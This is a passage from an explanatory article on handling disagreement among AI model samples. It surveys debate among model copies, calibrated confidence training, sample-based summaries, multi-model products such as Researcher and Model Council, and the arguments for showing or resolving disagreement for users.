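| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (could be chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of initially divided groups whose copies reflected alone. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the final answer was the original majority's in 73% to 83% of cases. After twelve rounds, three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, so a user told that all the copies agreed would be getting roughly one opinion.

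The written arguments may not explain the change either. Batra and colleagues made instances answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. At that point, 65% of Qwen's changed answers were already in place, compared with 22% for instances that reflected alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore come after the decision it appears to support.

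The lone instance in the share-plan case would still have some chance of prevailing, even with one message against nine, because its quotation is a good argument. When the researchers separated each message into its answer and its reasoning, the reasoning influenced Qwen about twice as much as the answer did.

Discussion works even less well when only some of the agents have the decisive evidence. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which four agents had to reach a decision. The evidence they had in common pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, although Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. If instances have read different documents, pooling the documents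 is safer than having the instances debate.

### Stated confidence

A model can also attach a probability to one answer. This takes little compute, but the number could mean either the chance that the answer is right or the chance that the model would give it again. "60% sure" fairly describes how often the ten samples about the share plan gave the same answer, but the woman would probably take it as the chance that her deadline is 90 days away.

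Developers can train a model to state the chance that it is right. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages them to guess, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence q as well, and scores it with a rule that favours honest probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, which penalises the model by (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average penalty is

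p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.36 if it states 95%.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after this kind of training, the model's written confidence scores cluster at a few values shared by right and wrong answers, which can limit how informative they are. Its method computes confidence directly instead of having the model write it as text. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written score but also trains on the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

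Training a model to report its own agreement rate can fail in a simpler way, when nearly all the training examples have the same target confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers sampled the small model Gemma 3 4B ten times on each of 2,000 questions. It was right all ten times on 48% of them and wrong all ten times on 36%. A filter then removed the questions whose most common answer was wrong. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target confidence of 95%, so the model couldn't learn when to state a low number, and its best strategy was to write 95% every time.

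Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* by training models to give each sentence a confidence that matched the agreement between samples. They increased the reward when a model also correctly predicted how good the match would be. A second model then turned the numbers into phrases such as "probably". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama 3.1-8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83, averaged over ten sets of questions. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help. In the same comparison, an earlier method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trained models on hedged answers, brought Llama to 0.66.

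After training, the small models were still less accurate than the large ones. Llama answered 41% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5. A user who wants the right answer would still do better with GPT-5, even though its confidence predicts less reliably whether it would give the same answer again.

Stated confidence and sampling work well together for predicting whether an answer is right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the confidence stated with a single mathematics answer had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as the agreement between two samples. Combining the stated confidence from eight samples raised the AUROC to 0.81. Outside mathematics, the gain was less than half as large, and most of it came from the first five samples.

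People respond to hedges. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers opened with a first-person hedge, participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Whether a hedge helps may therefore depend on its wording, and the benefit requires that hedges appear mostly on wrong answers.

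### Describing the spread of answers

Unlike a percentage, a summary can give the user the rival answers and the reasons for them. Asking the model what else it might have answered would take the least compute. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues tested whether models can do this truthfully in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (2025). They judged each summary by how well it helped another model fill in missing words in new answers to the same question. A summary that captured the full range of answers should help as much as the answers themselves.

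Across 16 models, directly asking a model to summarize all the possibilities was not consistently better than taking one ordinary answer, and four reasoning models did no better. Gemma 3 27B scored 100 for an ordinary answer, 113 for a summary and 120 for a summary after reasoning, where lower is better. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B listed several possibilities even though its samples all gave the same answer. Such lists would lead users to check answers that the model would have given every time.

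Summaries based on real samples were more faithful. Gemma 3 27B scored 97 when it drew ten answers and then summarised them. The computer can draw the samples in parallel, so this took only 3.7 seconds on average across the 16 models, compared with 1.6 for a single answer. Summaries based on samples also mentioned the true answer more often, on 76% of questions in one set, compared with 71% for single answers. Part of that gain is to be expected, since a text that names three candidates is more likely to include the right one.

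Sampling can still miss rare answers. If a model gives the 30-day answer one time in ten, ten samples have a 35% chance of not including it (0.9¹⁰), and twenty have a 12% chance. The coordinator may also discard it as noise, as in the medical case, so a designer who wants to keep unusual warnings should tell the coordinator to retain any answer that quotes a source.

### What products and interfaces show

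Several products now run more than one model on a question, but they handle the models' answers differently. Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that writes long reports, has two options. In Critique, GPT writes a report and Claude checks it for gaps and for key statements that lack citations before the user sees it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. In Model Council, GPT and Claude answer the question separately, and the user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each one adds (Microsoft).

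When users let the software choose, Researcher defaults to Critique, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (March 2026). Most people will therefore get a single reviewed report, and those who want to see a disagreement have to ask.

The search company Perplexity offers Model Council to subscribers on its most expensive plans. It puts a question to three models, then combines their outputs into one answer that shows where they agreed and differed (Castellano, in *What is Model Council?*). Mozilla.ai's code review tool sorts comments by whether several models agree on them, the models disagree, or only one model raised the point (*The Star Chamber*). Keeping the last group separate would leave a lone warning visible so that a programmer could test it by running the code.

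All these products compare models from different companies, whose errors overlap less than those of repeated samples from one model. A product could show ten samples from one model in the same layout, but agreement among them would be weaker evidence that an answer is right. Readers would also have to pick the right answer themselves, as in the experiments with several AI advisers.

Marking the doubtful parts of a single text is less work for the reader. *RELIC*, a 2024 paper by Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, describes an interface that draws many answers to one prompt and highlights the claims on which they vary. Ten people tried it and found it useful for checking a text, but that is too few to show whether such marks improve decisions. In the share-plan answer, the software could highlight only "90 days", and the woman could click on it to see the clause about competitors. If the same error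 appears in every answer, it would stay unmarked, and readers might assume the claim is correct.

### Using disagreement without showing advice

Another approach hides the AI's answer from the person until they have given their own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call it a hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

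The researchers calculated how this would have worked using more than 41,000 human judgements recorded in ten earlier studies, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. In all ten studies, the tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. A second person had to step in on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the study.

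The tree's gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People who saw wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided with the first 47% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13, so people with advice ended up right in about 18 of these 34 cases and the tree in about 21.

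This advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of these cases, and on people being able to do the task. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right only 51% of the time, and in three comparisons the tree did worse than showing them advice with an explanation. The method also needs a second person, which a hospital may have but someone at home with a share plan usually does not. She could still use part of it by writing down her own reading of the rules before asking the assistant. If the two readings differ, she has a reason to reread the clause or call the company.

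### Company guidelines

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their models should express doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also asks for more explicit caution when a mistake could do serious harm. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty where it matters, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

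When ten samples split six, three and one, answering "90 days" without mentioning the split fits poorly with either document. The model wrote that answer without access to the other nine, so it cannot follow the rule by itself. The software has to pass the count, or the conflicting answers, back to a model that can report them.

### Arguments for showing disagreement

Yona and colleagues base their case on honesty. They want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. A developer can test this without an answer key, because it depends only on the model's behavior. But users care about whether the answer is correct, and when every sample repeats the same mistake, an honest report of confidence still misleads them. Yona and colleagues accept this and say that only improving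 the model's knowledge can remove such errors.

Showing doubt also gives users answers that a more cautious system would withhold. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model was wrong 25% of the time, and its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as in published tests (an AUROC of 0.71). To cut the error rate to 5% by refusing to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it hedges instead, users still get those answers and know which ones to check. This works only if users check them, and many participants in the experiments on contradictory answers just followed the AI less often.

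Users also have a right to judge some questions for themselves. If the woman had asked whether to use her options at all, the samples might have split over how much risk she should take, and a vote would have made that choice for her. But the plan's deadline doesn't depend on her judgement, so giving her the right clause would serve her better than asking her to weigh three readings of it. Questions often involve both kinds of issue, so a system might settle the deadline first and then lay out the reasons for and against buying.

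### Arguments for resolving it first

Users may find conflicting answers confusing and take them as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that people prefer decisive answers and constant hedging gets in the way. They reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code while the rest of the text reads normally. They also want models to explain where the doubt comes from. "It depends on whether you are joining a competitor" would have helped the woman far more than "I'm not certain", because she knows whether she is joining one and the model may have overlooked the question.

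People can also misread a display of the model's disagreement. If it shows that ten samples split six, three and one, readers may treat the split like an opinion poll and side with the six. A unanimous display is even riskier if all the samples share the same error. Designers could reduce these risks by reporting how often the model has been right on similar questions when its samples split the same way, which requires testing it against known answers. Hiding the split can also mislead readers, because a single firm answer looks more certain than it is.

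The last objection is that reading three answers and their reasons takes longer than reading one, while software can often find the decisive clause in seconds. For most questions, this is a good reason to let the system resolve the disagreement. The reason is weaker when the system has nothing to check its answers against, because the user then gets a guess that looks like a checked answer. It also matters how easily the user can see the other answers. If the assistant had told the woman "90 days" and kept the other two answers one click away, she could have found the 30-day clause, but only if something in the reply had given her a reason to click.
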